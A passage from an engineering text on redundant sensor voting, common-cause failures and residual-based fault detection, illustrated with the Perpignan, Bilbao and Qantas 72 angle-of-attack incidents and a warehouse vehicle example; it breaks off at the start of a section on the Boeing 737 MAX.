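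The stall warning is the clearest example of a hidden dependence. It uses the measured angle between the wing and the airflow, but the aircraft's computers accept that angle only while the measured speeds are plausible. After 54 seconds of continuous warning, the speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot later took the correct action and pushed the nose down, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted.

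## Measuring with redundant sensors

The Air France crew lost two airspeed displays within moments, probably because the same ice reached more than one probe. Installing several sensors is therefore not enough. A designer also has to decide how many channels to use, how to keep them independent and how to combine their readings.

### The number of channels

Healthy channels can outvote faulty ones when they are in the majority, so masking $f$ simultaneous faults takes $2f+1$ channels, or three for one fault and five for two. If the system excludes each faulty channel before the next fault occurs, four channels are enough for two faults, because the remaining three can mask the second. Fail-silent channels don't need to be outvoted, so $f+1$ of them are enough.

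How many faults to plan for depends largely on how long the function has to last. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) describes the usual practice for airliners. Typically, automatic landing, which takes a few minutes, has to keep working after any single failure, while fly-by-wire controls, which move the control surfaces by electrical signals, have to work for the whole flight and survive two failures. The warehouse vehicle can stop almost anywhere, so surviving one sensor fault is enough, and a company that can tolerate interrupted deliveries might manage with two sensors and a rule to stop when they disagree.

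### Keeping the channels independent

Hitt and Mulcare consider common-mode failures, their term for common-cause failures, the dominant threat in safety-critical avionics, ahead of physical hardware faults. They describe three ways a single fault can disable every copy, and each has a counterpart in the warehouse.

A physical event can affect all the redundant sensors at once, as when a forklift splashes mud across a bumper that carries all three range sensors. Mounting one of them higher helps. Every sensor can also contain the same development mistake, such as software that mistimes echoes in the cold. Moving the sensors apart doesn't help with that, but using a channel with a different design does. A fault can also spread, as when a short circuit in one sensor lowers the supply voltage of the other two. Separate fuses and cables contain the fault.

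Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several channels to that cause. Designers can often do more about the coupling factor. They can't keep mud out of a loading bay, for example, but they can mount the three sensors apart so that mud is less likely to disable all of them. Maintenance is also a coupling factor, though design drawings do not show it. If one technician calibrates all three sensors with a wrongly marked gauge, their readings will agree but all be wrong. Dividing the work between two people with two gauges ensures, at little cost, that the three sensors do not all depend on the same technician or gauge.

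### Forming one value from three readings

Suppose the vehicle is 1.5 m from the wall and has three range sensors. Two read correctly, apart from normal scatter, and the third is faulty. The table compares three ways of combining their readings: the median (the middle reading), the mean, and the most cautious value, which for a distance is the shortest.

| Fault in the third channel | Its reading | Median | Mean | Shortest |
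|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 3 m | 3.00 m | 1.50 m | 2.00 m | 1.50 m |
| Bias, too long | 1.80 m | 1.50 m | 1.60 m | 1.50 m |
| Bias, too short | 1.20 m | 1.50 m | 1.40 m | 1.20 m |
| Spike, too long | 9.00 m | 1.50 m | 4.00 m | 1.50 m |
| Spike, too short | 0.10 m | 1.50 m | 1.03 m | 0.10 m |

The median works well in every row because a single wrong reading cannot push it outside the range of the two good ones. The fault still has a small effect. When one channel always reads too long, the median is the longer of the two good readings, which is on average 2.8 cm too long with a scatter of 5 cm.

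The mean includes a third of a faulty sensor's error. This is dangerous with the frozen sensor, because its error grows as the vehicle approaches the wall. A filter set to intervene at 1.54 m, as calculated earlier, would do so at a true distance of 0.81 m. The vehicle travels another 0.34 m while the system switches to the fallback and brake force builds up, and it hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The mean is better than the median only when no sensor is faulty. It then reduces the scatter from 5 cm to 2.9 cm, whereas the median reduces it to 3.3 cm.

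Taking the shortest reading protects against sensors that read too long, even if two of the three do. But any sensor that reads too short can stop the vehicle, and even with three healthy sensors the result is about 4 cm too short on average. The rule also works only when it is clear which direction of error is safer. Underestimating the distance to a wall is safer than overestimating it, but an insulin pump has no safer direction because a glucose reading that is too high or too low can harm the wearer.

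Many systems first reject a reading that lies too far from the others and then average the rest. This keeps the low scatter of the mean, but whether a faulty reading is rejected can depend on where the distance is measured from. If one of three channels is wrong by 0.3 m and the other two are correct, the faulty reading lies 0.3 m from the median but only 0.2 m from the mean, because it shifts the mean by 0.1 m. The rejection logic can also have gaps. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a safety notice from Australia's transport accident investigator, describes one in the flight control computers of the Airbus A330 and A340. The computers used the average of two of the three measured angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), with a 1.2-second "memorisation" period. In a very specific situation, repeated spikes from one of the three units could still make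 the computers command the nose down.

Holding an old value for a fixed time is risky because a second spike may arrive just as the hold ends. Airbus's redesign dropped the 1.2-second hold. The new software checks the three values for consistency and each one for oscillation, and if a unit fails either check, the software rejects it for the rest of the flight. This stops an intermittently faulty unit from returning at a bad moment, but it reduces redundancy even if the disturbance was temporary.

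### Voting on a shutdown

A protective system often needs only a yes-or-no decision on whether to shut down. Each channel compares its reading with a limit and votes for a shutdown when the reading passes it, and a voting rule sets how many votes are needed. "Two out of three", written 2oo3, means that two of the three channels must vote for a shutdown. Plant Services' *Don't gamble with control safety and reliability* (2010) points out that the notation is ambiguous, since "one out of two" can also mean that one working device of two is enough to keep the plant running. Here the first number is always the number of votes needed for a shutdown.

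These rules correspond closely to the ones for values. At least two of three readings lie below a limit exactly when their median does, so two-out-of-three voting gives the same decision as comparing the median with the limit. One-out-of-two voting corresponds to taking the shorter of two distances, and two-out-of-two voting to taking the longer.

Suppose each channel of the warehouse vehicle calls for braking when its reading drops below 1.54 m, and one channel is faulty:

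| Fault in one channel | One out of two | Two out of two | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 3 m | Brakes on time | Never brakes | Brakes on time |
| 0.3 m too long | Brakes on time | Brakes 0.3 m late and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s | Brakes on time |
| Spike, too short | Stops needlessly | Drives on | Drives on |
| Spike, too long, just at the limit | Brakes on time | Brakes one reading late | Brakes on time |

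Two-out-of-two voting is a poor choice for preventing collisions with a wall. It makes sense where an unnecessary shutdown is itself dangerous or very expensive and other safeguards cover the hazard.

The arithmetic is short. Let each channel fail to call for a needed shutdown with probability $p = 0.01$, and let the channels fail independently. One out of two fails only if both channels fail, two out of two fails if either does, and two out of three fails if at least two do:

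$$P_{1oo2} = p^2 = 0.0001$$

$$P_{2oo2} = 1 - (1-p)^2 = 0.0199$$

$$P_{2oo3} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003$$

So a second channel makes the protection either a hundred times better or twice as bad, depending on the rule.

The same formulas apply to unnecessary shutdowns, but with those for one out of two and two out of two swapped. Suppose each channel also calls for a stop without reason on one day in a hundred and keeps doing so until the evening check. One out of two then halts the vehicle needlessly on about 2% of days, two out of two on 0.01%, and two out of three on 0.03%. Plant Services illustrates the same trade-off with a device that causes a nuisance trip in 4% of years and an unsafe failure in 2%. Of the redundant arrangements it compares, one out of two lasts longest before an unsafe failure but has the shortest time to a nuisance trip. Two out of three is popular because it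 does well on both measures, though it requires a third sensor.

### Shared causes in the arithmetic

The calculation so far assumed that channels fail independently, and small departures from this assumption overturn it. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels together:

$$P_{1oo2} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2, \qquad P_{2oo3} \approx \beta p + 3\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

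With $\beta = 0.1$, the shared part is 0.001 in both formulas. The independent part is 0.00008 for one out of two and 0.00024 for two out of three.

| Rule | Fails to stop, independent channels | Fails to stop, 10% common-cause | Needless stop, independent channels | Needless stop, 10% common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
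| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

When a tenth of sensor failures have a shared cause, a one-out-of-two design is eleven times as likely to fail as a calculation assuming independence suggests. Its advantage over two out of three also nearly disappears, which is a good reason to add the third sensor and avoid most needless stops. At $p = 0.01$, shared causes outweigh independent ones in a one-out-of-two design once $\beta$ exceeds about 1%. In this model, adding sensors can improve on a single channel by at most a factor of $1/\beta$, which is ten here.

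IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, uses the same idea with more detail. It calculates the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the protection does not work when something calls for it. A hidden fault stays in place until the next proof test, so a channel with a rate $\lambda_{DU}$ of dangerous undetected failures and a test interval $T$ is unavailable for about $\lambda_{DU}T/2$ of the time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop on the standard's formulas, gives a worked example with three pressure transmitters, voting two out of three, that close two valves. Leaving out the small terms for repair and for faults that the electronics report at once, the transmitters' formula reduces to

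$$P_{2oo3} \approx \big((1-\beta)\lambda_{DU}T\big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{\lambda_{DU}T}{2}$$

Each transmitter has a dangerous undetected failure rate $\lambda_{DU}$ of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour and a common-cause fraction of 10%, and is tested yearly. A single transmitter would fail on demand with probability 0.0022. For three together, the full formula gives 0.000236, about nine times lower, and shared causes contribute 93% of that probability. Two transmitters voting one out of two would reach about 0.000225.

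The first term is larger than three times the square of the average unavailability, which would be $0.75(\lambda_{DU}T)^2$, because the unavailability of channels tested on the same day peaks at the same time, just before the next test. If technicians stagger the tests, the peaks no longer coincide, and they can find a shared fault at whichever test comes first. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides formulas for both simultaneous and staggered testing.

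Common-cause fractions in this literature mostly range from a few per cent to about 10%. The worked example uses 10% for the transmitters and valves and 2% for the logic modules. For two-out-of-three voting, the standard multiplies the fraction by 1.5, because three channels contain three pairs and the loss of any pair defeats the vote. This raises the transmitters' figure from 0.000236 to 0.000344. If the yearly test reveals only 90% of hidden faults, the figure nearly doubles, to 0.000676. But the valves account for 0.00105 of the original total of 0.00129, so a fourth transmitter would hardly change the plant's safety.

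These inputs are all imprecise. The 61508 Association says that people typically use the most conservative common-cause fraction without properly evaluating their own installation. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, warns that failure rates can differ by more than a factor of ten between databases, and that the usual methods for estimating common-cause failures rely partly on expert opinion. Such errors don't change the ranking of the voting rules, but they mean that a third significant digit in a calculated probability tells the reader very little.

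### Perpignan, November 2008

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean off Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew were demonstrating the automatic protections that keep an A320 from stalling. These protections depend on the measured angle of attack.

The A320 has three sensors for this angle, each with a small vane that turns with the airflow. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage without covering the sensors. *Hands across the sea*, by two of BEA's investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), describes how water entered two of the sensors and froze during the cruise, stopping both vanes at almost the same angle. *Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the values from BEA's final report, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

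Those were normal angles for cruising flight, so all three sensors presumably still agreed when two of them froze, and comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning. The readings would have diverged only when the aircraft slowed down and its true angle of attack rose, and from then on the two frozen sensors formed the majority.

About 40 minutes after the vanes froze, the crew reduced thrust and let the speed fall, waiting for the protections to act. They did this at around 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for such checks. The protections never triggered because the two frozen sensors kept showing a harmless angle, which also made the speed limits on the pilots' displays wrong. The third sensor was still working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots.

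The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the flight control system changed to a mode without automatic trim, nobody adjusted the stabiliser by hand. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning.

BEA attributed the accident to the loss of control after an improvised demonstration, and the altitude, the lack of preparation and the handling of the trim all contributed. The frozen sensors would probably have gone unnoticed on an ordinary flight, since airline crews rarely come near a stall, but this crew approached one deliberately. Hidden faults in protective systems typically do no harm until someone needs the protection.

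In the terms used above, the water was the root cause and the unprotected rinsing was the coupling factor. Adding more vanes of the same type would not have removed this coupling, because the same hose could have wetted those too. The aircraft's computers also estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, which did not depend on the vanes. The mismatch between the estimates was a clue to the fault and triggered a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice the message.

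An incident six years later shows the voting rule more clearly. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to BFU (2015), the German accident investigation authority, the flight control computers compared each sensor's value with the mean of all three and rejected any sensor that deviated by more than a threshold. They used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations unless they had rejected one of them. This rule explains how a working third sensor could have no influence on the protections at Perpignan.

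On the A321 the same kind of fault had the opposite effect. The angle at which the protection activates decreases as the aircraft flies faster, and it fell below the frozen angle. The protection then activated without cause and pushed the nose down, until the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one. The crew regained level flight 4,000 feet lower but had to keep pulling on the sidestick for most of the next hour. A failure message had pointed to sensor 3, so they switched off its unit first, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then compared the recorded values and suspected sensors 1 and 2. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers went into a mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

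EASA made an emergency procedure for this situation mandatory a month later. After reports of multiple probe blockages, a US Department of Transportation rule required new software in the flight control computers across the A320 family.

### When receivers get different values

The voting rules above assume that a faulty channel delivers the same wrong value to every receiver. A weak signal or worn connector can instead cause receivers to read different values. Suppose one computer controls the warehouse vehicle's left wheel, another controls the right, and both apply the two-out-of-three rule. Near the limit, sensor A calls for braking and sensor B does not yet. Sensor C's signal is marginal, and only the left computer decodes it as a call to brake. The left wheel brakes while the right wheel keeps driving, so the vehicle swerves even though both computers followed the rule correctly.

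Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. Three computers cannot solve the problem by exchanging the values they received. If two reports about C contradict each other, the computer that receives them cannot tell whether C sent two different values or another participant garbled the value when passing it on. A general solution for $m$ such faults takes $3m+1$ participants and $m+1$ rounds of exchange, so a single fault requires four participants and two rounds.

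In the pilots' forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight*, BOAC, PBL and NigelOnDraft (2010) discussed the Perpignan accident, and one of them argued that reliably detecting two such sensor failures takes seven sensors. That is correct for two Byzantine faults, but five sensors would have been enough at Perpignan if the water had not reached a third sensor. A frozen vane supplies the same wrong angle to every receiver, so the three healthy sensors would have formed a majority.

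### Trained networks as channels

A camera with a trained network can serve as a range channel, and several networks can vote. Copies of one network are of little use for voting because they make the same errors. It is harder to tell how independent two separately trained networks are.

Networks trained on the same data can share the same errors. If the data contain no glass walls, every network will probably misjudge them. If the people who labelled the data made a systematic mistake, every network learns it. Networks with the same architecture also tend to extrapolate in similar ways where data are missing. Developers often adapt the same pretrained network, so two products from different companies may have inherited the same blind spot.

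Software engineers met this problem long before trained networks became common. They had several teams write the same program and let the versions vote, hoping that independent programmers would make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. In a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

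The effect of hard inputs is easy to calculate. Suppose 2% of the scenes in the warehouse are hard, with glass or mirrors, and a network misjudges the distance in 40% of them. In the other 98% it errs with probability 0.002. Overall it errs in about 1% of scenes, like the channels in the earlier arithmetic. Now let three such networks vote, and assume that within each type of scene their errors are completely independent:

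$$P_{2oo3} \approx 0.02\,(3 \cdot 0.4^2 \cdot 0.6 + 0.4^3) + 0.98\,(3 \cdot 0.002^2) \approx 0.007$$

The majority is wrong in 0.7% of scenes, which is hardly better than a single network (1%) and more than 20 times worse than independent channels (0.03%). The correlation between the errors of any two of these networks is only about 0.3, but this means that when one network errs, another also errs about 32% of the time. That is three times the common-cause fraction in the pressure transmitter example.

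Language models also make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared an architecture or provider, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

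The 60% comes from models answering benchmark questions, so it does not carry over to a camera measuring distances. The finding about accurate models is more worrying for a designer, because it suggests that buying the second network from another company may help less than hoped. The designer can run both networks on the same realistic scenes to measure how often they fail together, and should use that joint error rate instead of $p^2$ in the calculation.

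### Different sensors or copies of one

Redundant sensors of the same type can fail together. Adding a sensor that uses a different measuring principle can prevent this, provided it fails in different circumstances. A camera and a sensor that times light pulses can both miss glass because much of the light passes through it, even though they measure differently. An ultrasonic sensor receives an echo from glass, but it may miss a soft curtain that the camera detects easily.

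In the last example, two networks with the same hard scenes are both wrong in 0.32% of cases. If the ultrasonic sensor also errs in 1% of scenes but its hard scenes are unrelated to the camera's, both are wrong in 0.01%, which is 32 times less. Real pairs will fall between these figures, since dust or a loose bumper can affect both sensors. *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a much smaller gain. Its formula for unlike channels reduced the effective common-cause fraction by 4% to 28% in the case studies. The gain from a particular mixture of channels depends on which causes they still share.

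Mixing sensor types makes comparison harder. Two copies of a sensor with a scatter of 5 cm each differ by about 7 cm in normal operation, so a threshold of four standard deviations, 28 cm, just catches a bias of 30 cm. If an ultrasonic sensor scatters by 15 cm, its normal difference from a light-pulse sensor is about 16 cm, and the same rule gives a threshold of 63 cm, which is too high to catch the bias. The sensors may also disagree when both are right. In front of an open door, a narrow light beam measures the distance to the far wall, while the wide cone of ultrasound returns an echo from the door frame.

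Taking the median of two light-pulse sensors and one ultrasonic sensor lets the two that share a weakness outvote the third, as happened on the A320. At a glass wall 1.5 m away, both light-pulse sensors might read 6 m and the ultrasonic sensor 1.5 m, which gives a median of 6 m. A better arrangement first combines the two light-pulse readings and then takes the shorter of that result and the ultrasonic distance. The vehicle then brakes for the glass wall, but it will also brake unnecessarily for some door frames.

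## Detecting a faulty reading and withdrawing

The warehouse vehicle's safety layer cannot take a majority vote when it has one range sensor and a rough reference, or two sensors that disagree, so it has to disconnect the learned controller without making the vehicle lurch. For ordinary sensors, engineers do this in six steps: compute a residual, compare it with a threshold, confirm the result over several readings, disconnect the controller without a jump in the command, announce the failure, and keep the controller disconnected until someone resets it.

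### Where the expected value comes from

The simplest checks need almost no prediction of what the sensor should read. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a distance of 55 m in a hall that is 40 m long. A rate check rejects changes that are too fast. At 2 m/s the distance falls by 4 cm between readings, and noise gives the difference between two readings a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a limit of 32 cm per reading allows for the motion plus four standard deviations. This limit stops a spike from 1.5 m to 9 m but usually misses a sudden bias of 0.3 m. The check can detect the bias only when it first appears, because the biased distance then falls as smoothly as a correct one. It also rejects a correct reading when a worker steps out of the sensor's beam and the true distance jumps.

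A second sensor provides a better expected reading, and the residual is the difference between the two sensors' readings. This requires more hardware and a wider threshold.

A physical model can do the same job without a second range sensor. If the vehicle was 3.00 m from the wall and the wheels have since turned by 4 cm, the next reading should be 2.96 m. Engineers often automate this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next reading $\hat{y}_k$ from a model of the motion and then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error. The residual is

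$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

where $y_k$ is the actual reading. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use exactly this residual to compare two kinds of alarm, one that judges each reading by itself and one that takes the history into account.

### Thresholds and confirmation

The residual of the warehouse vehicle scatters with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, so a threshold of 0.2 m lies four standard deviations out. A normally distributed residual passes that limit, in one direction or the other, about once in 16,000 readings. That sounds rare, but the sensor delivers 180,000 readings an hour:

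$$180{,}000 \cdot 6.3 \times 10^{-5} \approx 11 \text{ false alarms per hour}$$

If each false alarm stops the vehicle for two minutes, the vehicle spends more than a quarter of its time waiting for a reset. Raising the threshold to 0.25 m reduces false alarms to one in ten hours, but larger errors then go unnoticed.

The usual solution is confirmation, which means disconnecting the controller only after several abnormal readings in a row. If the monitor requires three, and the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others, the probability that noise alone produces three in a row is $(6.3 \times 10^{-5})^3$, or about one false alarm in 2,500 years of continuous driving. Confirmation delays detection, because the third reading can arrive 0.06 s after the fault, by which time the vehicle has travelled 0.12 m. This delay is within the 0.10 s that the earlier time budget allowed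 for detection.

While it waits, the vehicle can ignore the suspect readings and extrapolate with the wheel count, as described earlier, so that a single spike cannot postpone braking. The extrapolation adds an error of only 6 mm over those 12 cm.

One good reading resets a count of consecutive bad readings to zero. If the alarm requires three in a row, a loose connector that repeatedly produces two bad readings and then a good one never triggers it. An up/down counter adds one for each bad reading and subtracts one for each good reading, but never goes below zero. With the same limit of three, the loose connector triggers the alarm at the fifth reading.

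Neither counter helps much with small errors. A bias of 0.3 m puts nearly every residual over the threshold. A bias of 0.15 m puts only one in six over, and the average wait for three in a row is about six seconds. At 0.1 m the average wait is 29 minutes, so biases below about 0.2 m can persist long enough to matter.

### The cumulative-sum test

Small errors leave evidence that a threshold on single readings discards, since the residuals all lean to the same side. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence:

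$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_k > \tau$$

Here $z_k = r_k/\sigma$ is the residual measured in standard deviations, $b$ is the allowance that $z_k$ must exceed to increase the sum, and $\tau$ is the threshold. A designer who wants to catch a bias of 0.1 m, which is two standard deviations, normally sets $b$ to half that, so $b = 1$. While the sensor is healthy, $z_k$ averages zero and the sum keeps falling back to zero. With a bias of 0.1 m, the sum grows by about one per reading. This sum detects only readings that are too long, which are the dangerous ones here. A second sum with the sign of $z_k$ reversed would detect readings that are too short.

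The table gives approximate average delays for $\tau = 15$ and for three consecutive residuals above 0.2 m.

| Bias | Three in a row | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.06 s | 0.07 s |
| 0.20 m | 0.28 s | 0.11 s |
| 0.15 m | 6 s | 0.16 s |
| 0.10 m | 29 minutes | 0.31 s |
| 0.05 m | 3 months | 5 s |

The cumulative sum and the threshold detect the large bias about equally fast, but the cumulative sum is far better at detecting the small biases. It also detects the drift of 2 cm per second sooner, provided the reference is independent. It raises an alarm in a little under four seconds, when the error is about 7 cm, whereas a threshold of 0.2 m takes ten seconds.

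Detection is this fast without allowing more false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of $e^h$ readings on the mean time to a false alarm when a sum of log-likelihood ratios has threshold $h$. (The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better a reading fits the faulty case than the healthy one.) With the settings above, that ratio is $2(z_k - 1)$, twice the amount each reading adds to the vehicle's sum, so $\tau = 15$ corresponds to $h = 30$. At 50 readings a second, the lower bound of $e^{30}$ readings is about 6,800 years.

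Lowering $\tau$ to 10 shortens the delay for a 0.1 m bias to 0.21 s, but the guaranteed time between false alarms drops to about 2,700 hours. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) notes that any detector with an adjustable threshold has this kind of trade-off. The trade-off is favorable for the cumulative sum because each extra unit of $\tau$ adds one reading of delay at this bias and makes the guaranteed time between false alarms about seven times longer.

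The allowance $b$ must be set as carefully as the threshold. Murguia and Ruths add the squared residual to the sum, which ignores direction and extends to many sensors at once. For one healthy sensor the squared residual averages 1 in these units, so $b$ must be larger than 1, or the sum will climb to any threshold even without a fault.

Murguia and Ruths also ask how much damage an attacker could do by falsifying a sensor without raising an alarm. A designer can treat such an attack as the worst possible undetected fault. Without noise, a constant error just under 0.2 m never trips the warehouse vehicle's single-reading threshold, but the cumulative sum eventually raises an alarm for any constant error above 0.05 m.

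### When the noise is not independent

The figures so far are based on independent noise in each reading. Real errors often last longer than 20 milliseconds. The sensor may smooth its own output, or a rough patch of wall may disturb several echoes in a row.

Suppose neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.9, so an error fades over about a fifth of a second. After one residual exceeds 0.2 m, the probability that the next one does too is about one third, whereas it would be one in 16,000 if the residuals were independent. Three in a row then occur about once an hour instead of once in 2,500 years. A test that examines only the scatter of single readings would miss the difference, because that scatter is still 0.05 m.

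Correlated noise also degrades the cumulative sum, which counts the same lasting error repeatedly. At this correlation, the standard deviation of a long sum is $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times what it would be with independent noise. Restoring the old false-alarm rate requires raising the threshold by a factor of roughly 19, which increases the delay in detecting a 0.1 m bias to nearly six seconds. That is too slow to be useful 3 m from a wall, but the test may still reveal a badly calibrated sensor on a long aisle.

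A reference can introduce lasting errors. With floor markers a metre apart, a wheel count that is 5% off stays within 5 cm of the truth. If dust covers the next few markers, the error reaches 0.2 m after 4 m of travel, and every reading from then on looks abnormal. Requiring more confirming readings does not help, because the fault is in the reference. Designers therefore need to count false alarms by running the monitor on long recordings of healthy driving, since multiplying probabilities can give an answer wrong by many orders of magnitude.

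### Faults that leave no residual

Better statistics cannot help if a fault does not change the residual. A frozen sensor is the simplest case. While the vehicle is parked, a sensor stuck at 3 m matches the expected reading of 3 m, and the vehicle has to travel 0.2 m before the residual reaches the threshold. The frozen vanes on the Perpignan aircraft went unnoticed in cruise for the same reason. A short test movement before each trip would expose a frozen range sensor while a collision is still unlikely.

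Slow drift disappears when the sensor under test also corrects the reference. This is how a Kalman filter normally works. Let the filter move its estimate by a fraction $L$ of each residual, and let the sensor's error grow by $\Delta$ between readings. For the vehicle, with noise left out, Murguia and Ruths's equations reduce to

$$r_{k+1} = (1 - L)\,r_k + \Delta$$

so the residual settles at $\Delta/L$. A drift of 2 cm per second is 0.4 mm per reading. With $L = 0.02$, the residual settles at 2 cm and stays there, while the estimated distance becomes more and more wrong. After fifteen seconds the error is about 0.3 m, and neither the threshold nor the cumulative sum raises an alarm. Even a sudden bias of 0.3 m is visible only briefly, because the residual drops below 0.2 m after 0.4 s as the filter adopts the false distance. A monitor that needs a full second of confirmation would miss it.

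A smaller $L$ makes the reference more independent but lets wheel errors build up. Designers can avoid this conflict by running a separate estimate for the monitor, using only data from the wheels and floor markers.

A comparison also fails to detect a fault that shifts both readings equally, as when a technician calibrates two range sensors with the same wrongly marked gauge. The wheel count would reveal that error because it does not depend on the gauge.

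### Disconnecting, announcing and resetting

After the alarm, the fallback should start from the command in force and change it gradually, as a returning controller should. If the learned controller was holding the steering 3 degrees to the left to compensate for a worn wheel, and the fallback starts with the steering straight, the vehicle swerves to the right. However, the last few commands may already reflect the bad reading, so a short memory of commands lets the fallback start from the one issued just before the first abnormal reading. The braking routine holds that steering angle and increases the deceleration smoothly to 2 m/s².

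The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which gives guidance on autopilots and related functions, separately covers acceptable jolts when an autopilot engages, alerts when it disengages, and warnings of a possible significant jolt. It nicknames these warnings "bark before bite".

An announcement of a disconnection should state which function is no longer available, so that whoever receives it knows what they must do without. If the disconnection is silent, everyone will still believe the system is complete when the next fault occurs. The system should also stay disconnected until a person has checked it, because an intermittent fault could otherwise clear temporarily and allow the controller to reconnect.

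### Qantas 72, October 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 seriously. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) concludes that the flight control computers commanded both drops in response to false angle-of-attack data, and rules out turbulence and pilot input as causes.

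Two minutes before the first drop, one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send brief false values marked as valid. Many of them arose when the unit combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and applied two rules to the differences:

- If one value strayed from the median for more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
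- If the first or second value strayed even briefly, they used the last good input for 1.2 seconds, the hold described earlier.

Each rule was reasonable on its own. The spikes were too short to trigger the first rule, so the faulty unit stayed in use. The second rule bridged a single spike well, but when the hold ended, the computers accepted the next average of the first and second values without comparing all three or limiting its rate of change as usual, so a spike at that moment was not filtered out.

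Airbus's simulations reproduced the first drop. The true angle of attack was 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees for roughly 0.4 seconds. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall by commanding nose-down elevator, one by 4 degrees and the other by 6. The captain pulled back at once, but his input had no effect for almost two seconds.

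The averaging made matters worse by bringing the spike below 30 degrees. The raw value was well above that limit and would have switched the computers to a mode without the first of these functions, leaving only 6 degrees of elevator. ATSB lists range checks on the individual values among the measures that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect. It also mentions limits on how fast each value may change, and comparisons between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch.

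Airbus had introduced the faulty rule to fix an earlier problem. In December 1991, during a test flight of the closely related A340, both sensors on one side of the fuselage temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct reading from the other side. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could safely fly on an old value during a dynamic manoeuvre, so the computers had to accept a new value afterwards.

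In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a false nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. The analysts found only one way this could happen, a simultaneous failure of two units, and calculated its probability as below one in a billion per flight hour. The supplier's failure analysis for the air data unit did not include repeated spikes. ATSB concluded that systematically examining every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have exposed the gap. The algorithm was unsound even though, as ATSB also points out, this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for its severity.

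The warehouse vehicle should end a hold only when a new reading passes the test that triggered the hold. If no reading passes in the time available, the controller has to disconnect.

The case also illustrates the last two steps of the method. When the computers did reject a unit under the first rule, they gave the crew no message. On this flight, false stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the crew could not silence them. Normal operation after a reset was also little evidence that the fault was gone. The same unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006 and had worked normally after someone switched it off and on again, before failing again in 2008. Within about a week of the 2008 accident, Airbus instructed crews to switch off an affected unit by hand (ATSB, 2011). The later software also prevents false stall warnings based on a rejected unit's angle.

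### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres at high angles of attack, they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down in those conditions, so that the pilot has to pull harder. It works only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. In the original design, a reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate it.

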